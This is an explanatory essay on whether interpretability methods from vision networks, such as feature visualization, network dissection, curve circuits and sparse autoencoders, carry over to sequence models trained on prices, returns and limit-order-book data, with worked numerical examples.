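# Whether interpretability methods for vision networks transfer to sequence models trained on market data

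## The networks, the market data and the question

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly correcting them on examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to recover them afterwards. In networks that classify photographs, they have found individual components that respond to curves or to the heads of dogs.

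Researchers in finance train similar networks on sequences of prices, returns and orders. It is far from settled whether the methods that worked on photographs also work on these networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of work on the internal mechanisms of networks had covered only convolutional networks for images and the BERT and GPT families of text models. They treat transfer to other families as an open question, though they cite early cases of methods that carried over from transformers to some state-space models. Even when a network for market data shares its design with an image classifier, its inputs mean something different.

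### From a sequence to a forecast

A forecasting network takes a window of past values and predicts one or more future values. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures the gap between forecast and outcome. The standard loss is the average squared error. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the networks by how they combine past values, and five designs matter for market data.

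A **multilayer perceptron** (MLP) treats the whole window as one list. Its basic part, the linear layer, multiplies every past value by a weight and adds up the products. An MLP stacks several such layers with a simple nonlinear function between them, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The design does not use the order of the days, so an MLP would learn just as well if someone shuffled them in the same way in every example. Even so, Wang and colleagues report competitive forecasts from DLinear, a model with only linear layers.

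A **convolutional network** slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the sequence and computes the same weighted sum at every position. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and +1 turns the five closing prices 100, 102, 104, 103 and 101 into 4, 1 and −3.

| Prices under the filter | Weighted sum | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 102, 104 | −100 + 104 = 4 | 4 |
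| 102, 104, 103 | −102 + 103 = 1 | 1 |
| 104, 103, 101 | −104 + 101 = −3 | 0 |

A final linear layer turns the last column into a forecast. With the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, it gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6, which could represent a predicted rise of 0.6 the next day. The filter in this toy network computes the price change over two days, and the zeroing step keeps only the rises. In a real network, training sets the weights, and many filters feed their outputs into further layers of filters. Image classifiers apply filters in the same way but in two dimensions, so the convolutional network is the sequence model most similar to the networks in which vision researchers made their discoveries.

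A **recurrent network** processes one value at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the earlier values. At each step it computes zₜ = σ(A zₜ₋₁ + b xₜ), where xₜ is the new value, zₜ₋₁ is the old state, A and b are weights and σ is a nonlinear function. Given five prices, the network updates its state five times, and a linear layer turns the last state into the forecast. *Tailored Architectures for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes how the long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that control which parts of the state to retain, update or forget. Everything the forecast depends on has to fit into the state, so information about an old price gets mixed with information about later ones.

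A **transformer** compares positions directly. For each position it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much the second position's value contributes to the first position's result. A single price carries little information without its neighbours, so many forecasting transformers first cut the series into short runs, called patches, and compare those.

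A **state-space model** also carries a state from step to step, but its update is linear and the nonlinear function comes only at the output. *FlowState* (2025) names this as the main advantage of state-space models over recurrent networks such as the LSTM. Mamba, a recent version, has an input-dependent gate that sets how much of the new value enters the state and how much of the old state persists. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that the gate makes the model easier to interpret, because a researcher can read the gate's value at every time step, whereas a transformer spreads the same kind of selection over many components. The researcher still has to find out what that value represents.

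### The market data

Market data reaches these networks in three main forms. The most familiar is the daily record of **open, high, low, close and volume**, which are the first, highest, lowest and last prices of the day and the number of shares traded. Sixty days of data make a table of sixty rows and five columns. Hourly and minute-by-minute records have the same format.

Many models take **returns** instead of prices as input. A return is the relative change in price over a period, (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) / pₜ₋₁, so the five prices above become four returns: +2.00%, +1.96%, −0.96% and −1.94%. Returns make a 20-dollar share comparable with a 2,000-dollar share. They also change what a filter measures. Doubling all five prices would double the toy filter's outputs but leave every return the same.

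The third form comes from the **limit order book**, the list of waiting buy and sell orders that an exchange keeps for each asset. *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting* (Briola, Bartolucci and Aste, 2024) describes the three kinds of order that change it. A limit order offers to trade a stated quantity at a stated price, and waits in the book until someone accepts it. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. A cancellation removes all or part of a waiting order. The highest waiting buy price is the best bid, and the lowest waiting sell price is the best ask. The mid-price is halfway between them, and the spread is the difference between them. Spreads are often measured in ticks, where a tick is the smallest price step, one cent on the NASDAQ exchange. If the best bid there is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.02, the mid-price is $20.01 and the spread is two ticks.

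A snapshot records the book at one moment. *DeepLOB* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2018) uses ten price levels on each side, with a price and a volume for each, so a snapshot has 40 numbers. Its network takes the latest 100 snapshots as a grid of 100 rows and 40 columns. In the paper's London Stock Exchange data, the book changed at irregular intervals averaging 0.192 seconds, so one grid spans about 19 seconds of trading. The grid has the shape of an image, but its neighbouring columns can hold a price and a number of shares, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph both measure light.

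Models of daily or hourly data usually predict the next prices or returns, or whether the price will rise. Models of the order book usually predict whether the mid-price will go up, go down or stay stationary. Comparing two single prices would give very noisy labels, so Zhang and colleagues compare averages on their London data. They compute (m₊ − m₋) / m₋, where m₋ is the mean of the previous k mid-prices and m₊ is the mean of the next k. A result above a chosen threshold counts as up, one below the negative of that threshold as down, and anything in between as stationary. For k up to 100, the past average comes from snapshots that the network also receives. A network can therefore beat chance on this label just by measuring how far the latest price is above or below its recent average, and researchers who inspect the network should expect to find units that do this.

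How well a model predicts affects what interpretability methods can find in it. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, Saidd (2026) trained nine networks on hourly data for 12 cryptocurrencies, currency pairs and stock indices. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error in 18 of 24 combinations of asset and forecast horizon. Yet across the benchmark, the forecasts got the direction right 50.08% of the time on average, which is about chance. A forecast that stays near the latest price can have a small error but contain almost no information about the price's direction. Order-book models can predict direction much better over very short horizons, though Briola and colleagues found that high forecasting power on NASDAQ stocks did not necessarily produce usable trading signals.

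### Units, features and explanations

A **unit** is a neuron or a convolutional channel (one filter and its outputs). Its **activation** is the number it computes from an input. The toy network above has one unit, whose activations at its three positions are 4, 1 and 0.

A **feature** is a property of the input that the network represents internally. A single unit may represent it, as the toy unit represents "the price rose over two days", or a direction may, meaning a particular weighted combination of many units. Finance papers often use "feature" to mean a column of the input data, such as open, high, low, close or volume. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretability field has no satisfying formal definition of the term.

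An **explanation** is any account of why a network produced an output or of what some part of it does. It can be a sentence, a formula, a set of scores or a heat map, which colours the parts of an input by their importance. For example, the toy network predicted a rise of 0.6 because the first three prices contributed 0.4 and the middle three 0.2. That explains the forecast for one input only, whereas an account of the network's filter, which measures rises over two days, applies to any prices. A researcher could collect hundreds of explanations of single forecasts and still not know what a single unit does, because many different internal calculations can give the same scores on the inputs at hand.

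An explanation can also be useful without describing how a model works. For example, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a diagnostic model that supports a decision by pointing to similar cases, which a doctor may find useful.

### Three tests of transfer

A method can "work" on market models in at least three senses, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

**The method runs.** This requires only that the calculation can finish and return a result. Gradient-based methods need a network whose output is differentiable with respect to its input, while methods that disturb the input need only run the network many times. Most networks allow both. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) applied nine heat-map methods of the kind used on images to time-series networks of four designs, including convolutional networks and an LSTM. Other methods depend on a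 particular component. For example, a method that examines convolution filters can't be used on a pure LSTM because it has none.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. This warning is relevant to price charts because an experienced analyst can find a plausible explanation for almost any past price movement.

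The checks therefore have to act on the model. One check replaces the trained weights with random numbers, which should change a faithful explanation. Another overwrites the highest-scoring inputs and measures how far the prediction moves. Löffler and colleagues used both. They overwrote either single time points or a connected stretch with average values, and they caution that overwriting a stretch favours methods whose high scores are clustered together. Overwriting single points avoids this bias. No method scored best on all six of their measures. Overwriting can also create inputs unlike any in the network's training data. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, to be settled for a given model, task and range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes every available measure as a proxy with its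 own assumptions.

**The method's output has a meaning that a person can state and check.** A perfectly faithful score may still be useless to a trader. In *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish structural opacity, where nobody can follow the calculation, from semantic opacity, where its steps correspond to nothing an expert in the subject would recognise. For a clinician, "onset of tachycardia" (the start of an abnormally fast heartbeat) is much more useful than "timestep 47". In an order book, "sellers withdrew from the best ask" might similarly be more useful than "row 47, column 12". De Felice and colleagues want designers to build such concepts into the network from the start, but a researcher studying an existing network can only look for them.

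Describing what a unit detects is easier than showing that the description is right. Sharkey and colleagues point out that even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in a network, the inputs that excite it often suggest a plausible description. A description becomes credible when it correctly predicts activations on new inputs, or how the output changes after ablation, the removal of the unit. Suppose someone describes the toy unit as a detector of steady upward trends. The prices 100, 90 and 105 do not rise steadily, yet the unit's activation is 5, higher than for any window in the table. This result contradicts "steady upward trend" but is consistent with "the last price is above the first".

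Guided Backpropagation, a method for drawing heat maps on images, shows how much the results of different tests can differ. It sends a signal from the network's output back to the pixels, drops the negative parts, and returns a crisp outline of the object. For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), researchers randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. Heat maps based on the plain gradient changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomised. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes this to the method's similarity to an edge detector, since the edges are in the photograph whatever the network has learned.

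Suppose an analyst applies the method to a convolutional network trained on daily prices. It would run without error. The nearest thing to an edge in a price series is a sudden jump, so the map would probably highlight the days with the largest moves, and the analyst might caption it "the model reacts to price shocks". If the map looked the same with random weights, it would not be faithful, and the caption would have no checkable meaning as a description of the network. The caption would correctly identify where the jumps were in the data, but it would give the analyst no way to predict how any unit, or the forecast, would respond to the next one.

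## What interpretability found inside vision networks

Researchers can describe some units in image classifiers well enough to predict how they will respond to a new image. Much of the early work used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Although the network was trained only to choose the correct class, it developed units that detect curves and dog heads.

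### Building an image that excites a unit

Researchers can learn what a unit detects by constructing an image that makes its activation as high as possible, a method called activation maximization or feature visualization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers look for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire most strongly.

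Unlike training, activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The researcher picks an objective a(x), such as the activation of one unit on the image x, and usually starts from random noise. A program then calculates the gradient ∇a(x), which states for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. It moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

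x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here η is the step size. The program then recalculates the gradient for the new image and repeats the step many times.

The toy filter from the previous section, with weights −1, 0 and +1, illustrates this on a row of three pixels whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If all three pixels start at 0.5, the weighted sum is 0. The gradient is the list of weights, so a step of size 0.1 changes the row to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the sum rises to 0.2. After five steps the row is 0, 0.5 and 1, the sum is 1, and the outer pixels have reached their limits. The row is now dark on the left and bright on the right, so on images this filter detects an edge.

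The objective can also be the average activation of a channel, the response of an entire layer, or the score for an output class. *Feature Visualization* (2017) recommends using class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The easiest way to raise the probability of "dog" is often to make every other class less likely, which produces a poor picture of a dog.

In a deep network, this procedure alone produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise that strongly activates the unit. The noise seems to come partly from the layers that shrink the image, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. It also resembles adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a constraint that favours more natural images. In its simplest form, the program maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures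 how unnatural the image is and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One common choice for R(x) penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. If it adds up the squared differences, the row 0, 0.5, 1 has a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while the row 0, 1, 0 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. This suppresses rapid variation from pixel to pixel, but it also penalizes real edges. Another approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, which removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. A stronger regularizer limits the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce. These images look the most like photographs, but it is unclear whether a detail came from the unit or from the generator. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several regularizers to get more recognizable pictures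 than earlier attempts.

### Finding real images that excite it

A simpler method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most, which are called dataset examples. This method needs no regularizer, and a researcher can also sample photographs that activate the unit only moderately.

The photographs that most strongly activate a unit can mislead because real photographs contain many things at once. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that many of the top photographs for one InceptionV1 unit showed clocks. Someone who saw only those photographs might call it a clock detector, but the unit was responding to curved edges. An image optimized to activate the unit helps because everything in it is there to raise the activation.

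Optimized images have the opposite weakness, since they show only an extreme case. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 whose optimized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Optimizing several images together, with an added term that pushes them to differ, produced some without eyes, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

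### Matching units to labelled concepts

Both methods end with a person looking at pictures and choosing a description. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this step with Broden, a dataset that combines several image collections labelled for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where a concept appears.

The method runs the network on every image and finds, for each unit, the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the region M above the threshold. It then compares M with the region L that carries a given label:

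IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The intersection over union (IoU) of a unit and a label is the number of pixels that the unit marks and the label covers, divided by the number in at least one of those regions, with both counts summed over the dataset. For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 3,000, and 600 pixels are in both, the union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 600 = 3,400 and the IoU is 600 / 3,400 ≈ 0.18.

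Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. In the lamp example, 154 shared pixels would be enough, so about 85% of the region the unit marked could lie outside any lamp. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes this cut-off as surprisingly low and notes that only a small fraction of units passed it even in the network with the most detectors. But some low scores are unavoidable, because a unit marks only 0.5% of positions, and its IoU with a concept that covers 5% of the same pixels therefore can't exceed 0.1. Bau and colleagues also report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

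Bau and colleagues had human raters check the automatic labels for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognize scenes. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method can assign only concepts that someone has already labelled, and Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to the dataset, whose colours and textures matched only a minority of the early units.

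Another of their experiments tested whether single units match concepts better than random directions in the network do. They used a rotation to replace the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network would classify just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual units, although the network's accuracy did not require it.

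A high IoU shows only a correlation. It doesn't show that the network uses a "lamp" unit to recognize lamps, or that removing the unit would make any difference.

### Curve detectors

The most thorough study of individual units examined ten in an early layer of InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as curve detectors, each for a different orientation. It gives seven arguments for this interpretation, four based on how the units behave and three on the weights around them.

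Activation maximization reliably produced curves, even with a term that pushed the images to differ. The dataset examples contained curves too. To test this, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated unit 3b:379. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and clear curves activated the unit most strongly.

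However, strong activations were very rare, and most images that activated the unit did so weakly and showed no obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation level by both its size and its frequency. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. They attribute the rest to noise and to subtle curves missed during labelling. By itself, 55% would be modest evidence for calling the unit a curve detector.

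Artificial images gave much stronger evidence. The researchers drew curves with known orientation and curvature, and some of them raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles excited the unit less than curves did, and rounding the corner raised the activation. Rotating a photograph that excited one unit gradually lowered that unit's activation and raised the activation of the unit for the next orientation. However, barely visible changes in a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

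The remaining arguments come from the weights. A first-layer filter's weights apply to pixels. In later layers, the weights apply to the activations of earlier units, so interpreting them requires knowing what those units detect. In InceptionV1, the layer before the study's ten curve detectors contains simpler curve detectors. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each simpler detector to each of the ten, with one weight for each relative position.

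When a simple detector and a later unit prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later unit therefore becomes active when the simple detector responds to short pieces of curve at points along a longer one. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights, so they reduce the later unit's activation. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation across the ten units. In the next layer, the units that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

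The researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, following this account. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial units approximated the responses of the real ones across a range of sizes and orientations. A wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to reproduce this behaviour. However, many smaller weights have no known role, and the unit might still respond to some other rare pattern. The researchers expected the work on the ten units to take a week, but it took months.

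Olah and colleagues call a group of connected features a circuit, and also found circuits for more complex features. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which inhibit each other over several layers. Later units combine them and respond to a dog head facing either way. Another unit detects cars from windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part.

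Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim they call universality. They had found curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. The same four networks contained units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody had expected these units, but their function was easy to describe once found. Olah and colleagues call the evidence for universality anecdotal. It covered a few simple features, and all the networks were trained on photographs.

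### Units with several meanings

Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One InceptionV1 unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, not some subtle property they share. Polysemantic units make circuits much harder to read, because a connection between two units with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relationships.

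Olah and colleagues traced one case to a unit that detects only cars. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. A layer with n units has only n directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes few errors as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

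Because of superposition, a list of units can miss some of the network's features. The rotation experiment shows that single units are still a better place to look for features than random mixtures of units. *Feature Visualization* reports the same impression from looking at images, where random mixtures often seem meaningful, but less often than single units do.

### Testing the pictures on people

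*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimized images help people predict the activations of units in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Reference images | Correct with optimized images | Correct with real photographs |
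|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 82% | 92% |
| One strongly activating image | 65% | 73% |

The optimized images helped, but ordinary dataset examples helped more. Participants were also more confident with real photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The study was small, with ten people in the main experiment and 23 in a second one that repeated its findings. The task was also deliberately made easy by taking the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's range.

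*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a much larger version of the experiment, with more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Real photographs again helped more than optimized images, with about 80% of answers correct. Accuracy fell sharply when the two new photographs produced less extreme activations, so people who can recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly may still understand little about how it responds to more typical images.

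### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimized images show almost anything. In their example, a unit F responds to feathers and a unit D to doughnuts. They add a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by activation maximization. Then they build a new unit A:

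A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a large constant. On a photograph, E is 1, the first term is zero and A equals F, so the unit responds to feathers. During activation maximization, E is 0, so A equals D and the procedure produces an image of a doughnut. The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different technique, they made the optimized images for all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

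Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks, since few networks contain deliberate traps. If an optimized image for "cat" showed what the network detects in cats, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats. They found that the network processed the two kinds of image largely along different paths. They also proved that optimized images are guaranteed to be reliable only when a researcher already knows a lot about the network. These results weaken any description that depends on optimized images alone. They weaken the account of curve detectors much less, because it also used photographs, drawn curves and the network's weights.

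### Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

By 2025, much of the work had moved from convolutional units to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was no generally accepted activation maximization method for these networks. Researchers now often train a second network on their activations, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a candidate feature and can be a direction across many units.

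Stevens, Chao and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They named features based on dataset examples, then tested the names by changing the features. For a photograph of a blue jay, they reduced the "blue feathers" feature and passed the altered activations to a classifier, which then predicted Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in a beach scene, the network relabelled the sand as earth or water and left the rest of the scene almost unchanged.

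CLIP also had a feature for accidents, which responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to the same pictures. The text in CLIP's training data is a plausible reason for the difference, though the models differ in other ways too. Most of this evidence is selected examples, so it doesn't show how many of the autoencoder's 24,576 features have a clear meaning.

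Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs with detailed labels for colour, shape and pattern. They matched each label to a small group of sparse autoencoder features. They then edited single attributes with an image generator, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the features for "spotted" switched on and those for "plain" switched off.

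Trained autoencoders clearly beat untrained ones on this test, but some established measures did not distinguish them. The Monosemanticity Score, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other, gave similar results for trained autoencoders, untrained ones and random numbers. Even the best autoencoders matched the labels much less closely than a linear probe, a simple model trained to read each attribute from the network's activations. The network therefore held information about the birds that the autoencoders had not isolated as separate features. For one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, up to a point, but did much worse on the edited photographs. So a feature can correlate with a label without responding to the attribute itself.

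In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), one model captioned parts of each image. A language model then used the captions from five strongly activating images to describe a feature and predict its activations on ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though nearly all the autoencoders reconstructed at least 90% of the variation in the activations. This score and the Monosemanticity Score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the standard measures.

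In a survey with 16 people and two features, the automated scores correlated at 0.62 with human scores, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score may also reflect poor captions rather than an unclear feature. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) lists existing uses of sparse features, such as improving classification and studying how written words in a picture mislead CLIP, but researchers still have no agreed way to measure how many of the features a person can understand.

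### What the work on images relied on

All of this research relied heavily on people's ability to recognize what is in a picture. Cammarata could sort hundreds of images by eye, and in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people with no experience of neural networks did as well as experts. Researchers developing regularizers could see at once whether the result was noise or a dog. When an early description was wrong, as with the dog's head that turned out to be fur, a few more pictures corrected it.

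Images are also easy to label and manipulate. The Broden dataset was possible because people can agree on which pixels show a lamp. A researcher can draw a curve at any angle, or edit a photograph so that only the pattern on a bird's breast changes, and then check a description of the network's behavior against an input whose content is known.

Finally, the networks were good at their task. InceptionV1 picks the right class out of 1,000 about 69% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Good performance means the network has learned something about the content of photographs, though it doesn't guarantee readable units, as the rotated version of AlexNet shows. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts a task requires. In their experiments, networks trained to recognize scenes, which contain many objects, had more concept detectors than networks trained to recognize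 single objects. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs, and so never given colour as input, developed almost no colour detectors.

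## Why features learned from market data are hard to name

Research on images relied on objects that people could recognize and label, but a chart of returns has none. A network's market forecasts may also barely beat chance, many different sets of features can produce the same forecast, and the market keeps changing.

How much these problems matter depends on the kind of name a researcher wants. A name like "the price rose over two days" describes a unit's input, so anyone can check it by calculation. "Investors are slow to react to good news" is a claim about the market, and it can be wrong even if the first description is right.

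### Recognizing a pattern by eye

Many people in finance believe that nobody could sort price series by eye as Cammarata sorted photographs, since real prices look random.

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2010), in *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?*, used an online game to test whether people can tell real price charts from shuffled ones. Players saw two moving charts. One replayed real prices, and the other used the same price changes in a random order, which keeps the size of every change but destroys any pattern in time. Players clicked on the chart they thought was real and learned at once whether they were right. Over 8,015 guesses, the 78 players beat chance on all eight data sets, which included gold, corn and the NASDAQ index. Finance professionals were right 73.6% of the time and everyone else 72.2%.

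People can learn to distinguish real price series from shuffled ones, but the players learned to do it by texture. The real chart was smoother than the shuffled one in some data sets and spikier in others, and players needed the feedback to find out which. On one data set they made only 506 correct choices out of 910, about 56%. Picking the spikier chart also doesn't identify what happened in the market. Hasanhodzic and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which many participants kept finding trends in price changes they knew were random. A researcher looking through the return series that activate a unit most strongly could easily make the same mistake, with no feedback to correct it.

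Calculation can replace visual inspection for part of the work. A program can compute the total return of a window exactly, or its volatility, which measures how widely the returns vary. It can also generate artificial series with a known property, much as the researchers drew curves at known angles. But it can't easily replace looking at a few more pictures and realizing that the "dog's head" is fur. With returns, the researcher has to think of a property before measuring it. This makes unfamiliar features hard to discover but does little to hinder checks for familiar ones.

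### A weak signal

In Young Cho helps lead machine-learning research at Jane Street, a large trading firm. In the firm's podcast *Finding Signal in the Noise* (2025), she compares market data with the text used for language models. She imagines having a hundred times as much data, of which 1% is useful and the rest is garbage, with no indication of which is which.

A short calculation gives a sense of the problem. Suppose a feature has a correlation of ρ = 0.05 with the next day's return. The share of the return's variance that it explains is the square of the correlation:

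ρ² = 0.05² = 0.0025 = 0.25%

The other 99.75% comes from elsewhere. With n independent observations, the standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n. For a correlation of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously, n has to satisfy 0.05 = 2/√n, so:

n = (2 / 0.05)² = 1,600

A year has about 252 trading days, so this takes more than six years of daily data. The amount of data needed rises quickly as the correlation falls.

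| Correlation with the next return | Variance explained | Observations needed | Daily data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 100 | 5 months |
| 0.10 | 1% | 400 | 1.6 years |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 1,600 | 6.3 years |
| 0.02 | 0.04% | 10,000 | 40 years |

With 1,600 daily observations, a feature whose true correlation with returns is 0.05 will have a measured correlation below two standard errors about half the time. Reducing that risk to one in five takes about 3,200 trading days, or nearly 13 years. A researcher who tests 1,000 features with no relation to returns should expect about 45 of them to pass the same test by chance.

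Showing that a feature predicts returns takes a lot of data. Finding out what a unit computes is much easier, because a researcher can feed the network as many windows as necessary and read each activation without noise. Similarly, a researcher can measure exactly how ablating a unit changes the forecast, but may need years of data to measure how it changes the forecast's accuracy.

The noise causes the most problems during training, because the network learns from the same unreliable returns and some of its features will fit chance patterns in the training data. Such a feature might have no short description, or we might describe it accurately and still learn nothing about the market.

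The problem is much smaller for order-book models, which have far more data. Sirignano and Cont (2018), in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, trained an LSTM to predict from NASDAQ order records whether a stock's next price move would be up or down. Prices in their data changed every 1.7 seconds on average, so 1,600 price changes take about 45 minutes. Three months of trading gave them millions of observations, although the advantage is reduced because neighbouring observations are not fully independent. Their network was about ten percentage points more accurate than linear models fitted to each stock.

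### Different features, same forecast

Suppose the last layer of a network has two features, recent momentum m and volatility v, both measured on a standard scale. The network forecasts the return as:

f = m − 0.5v

A second network has two other features, which are a rotation of the first pair:

u = 0.6m + 0.8v  
w = −0.8m + 0.6v

If its forecast is f = 0.2u − 1.1w, the two networks agree on every possible input.

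| m | v | u | w | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.44 − 0.44 = 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0.2 − 2.2 = −2 |

The first network's two features have familiar names, but u and w are mixtures that traders have no names for. The forecasts give no reason to prefer either pair.

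This is also true of image classifiers, as the rotated AlexNet showed. Yet training had put many recognizable concepts, such as curves, in single units, probably in part because most layers set each unit's activation to zero when it is negative. The example above works for any rotation because the forecast is a weighted sum. If the network first set negative values of m and v to zero, a rotation would generally change the forecast, so training could favor some directions over others.

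When the signal is weak, training favors the more predictive feature less reliably. Replacing a feature whose correlation with returns is 0.05 with one whose correlation is 0.04 lowers the explained variance from 0.25% to 0.16%. The average squared error rises by less than 0.1%, a difference that a few unusual days in the training data could easily reverse. Two training runs could therefore learn different features and reach almost the same loss.

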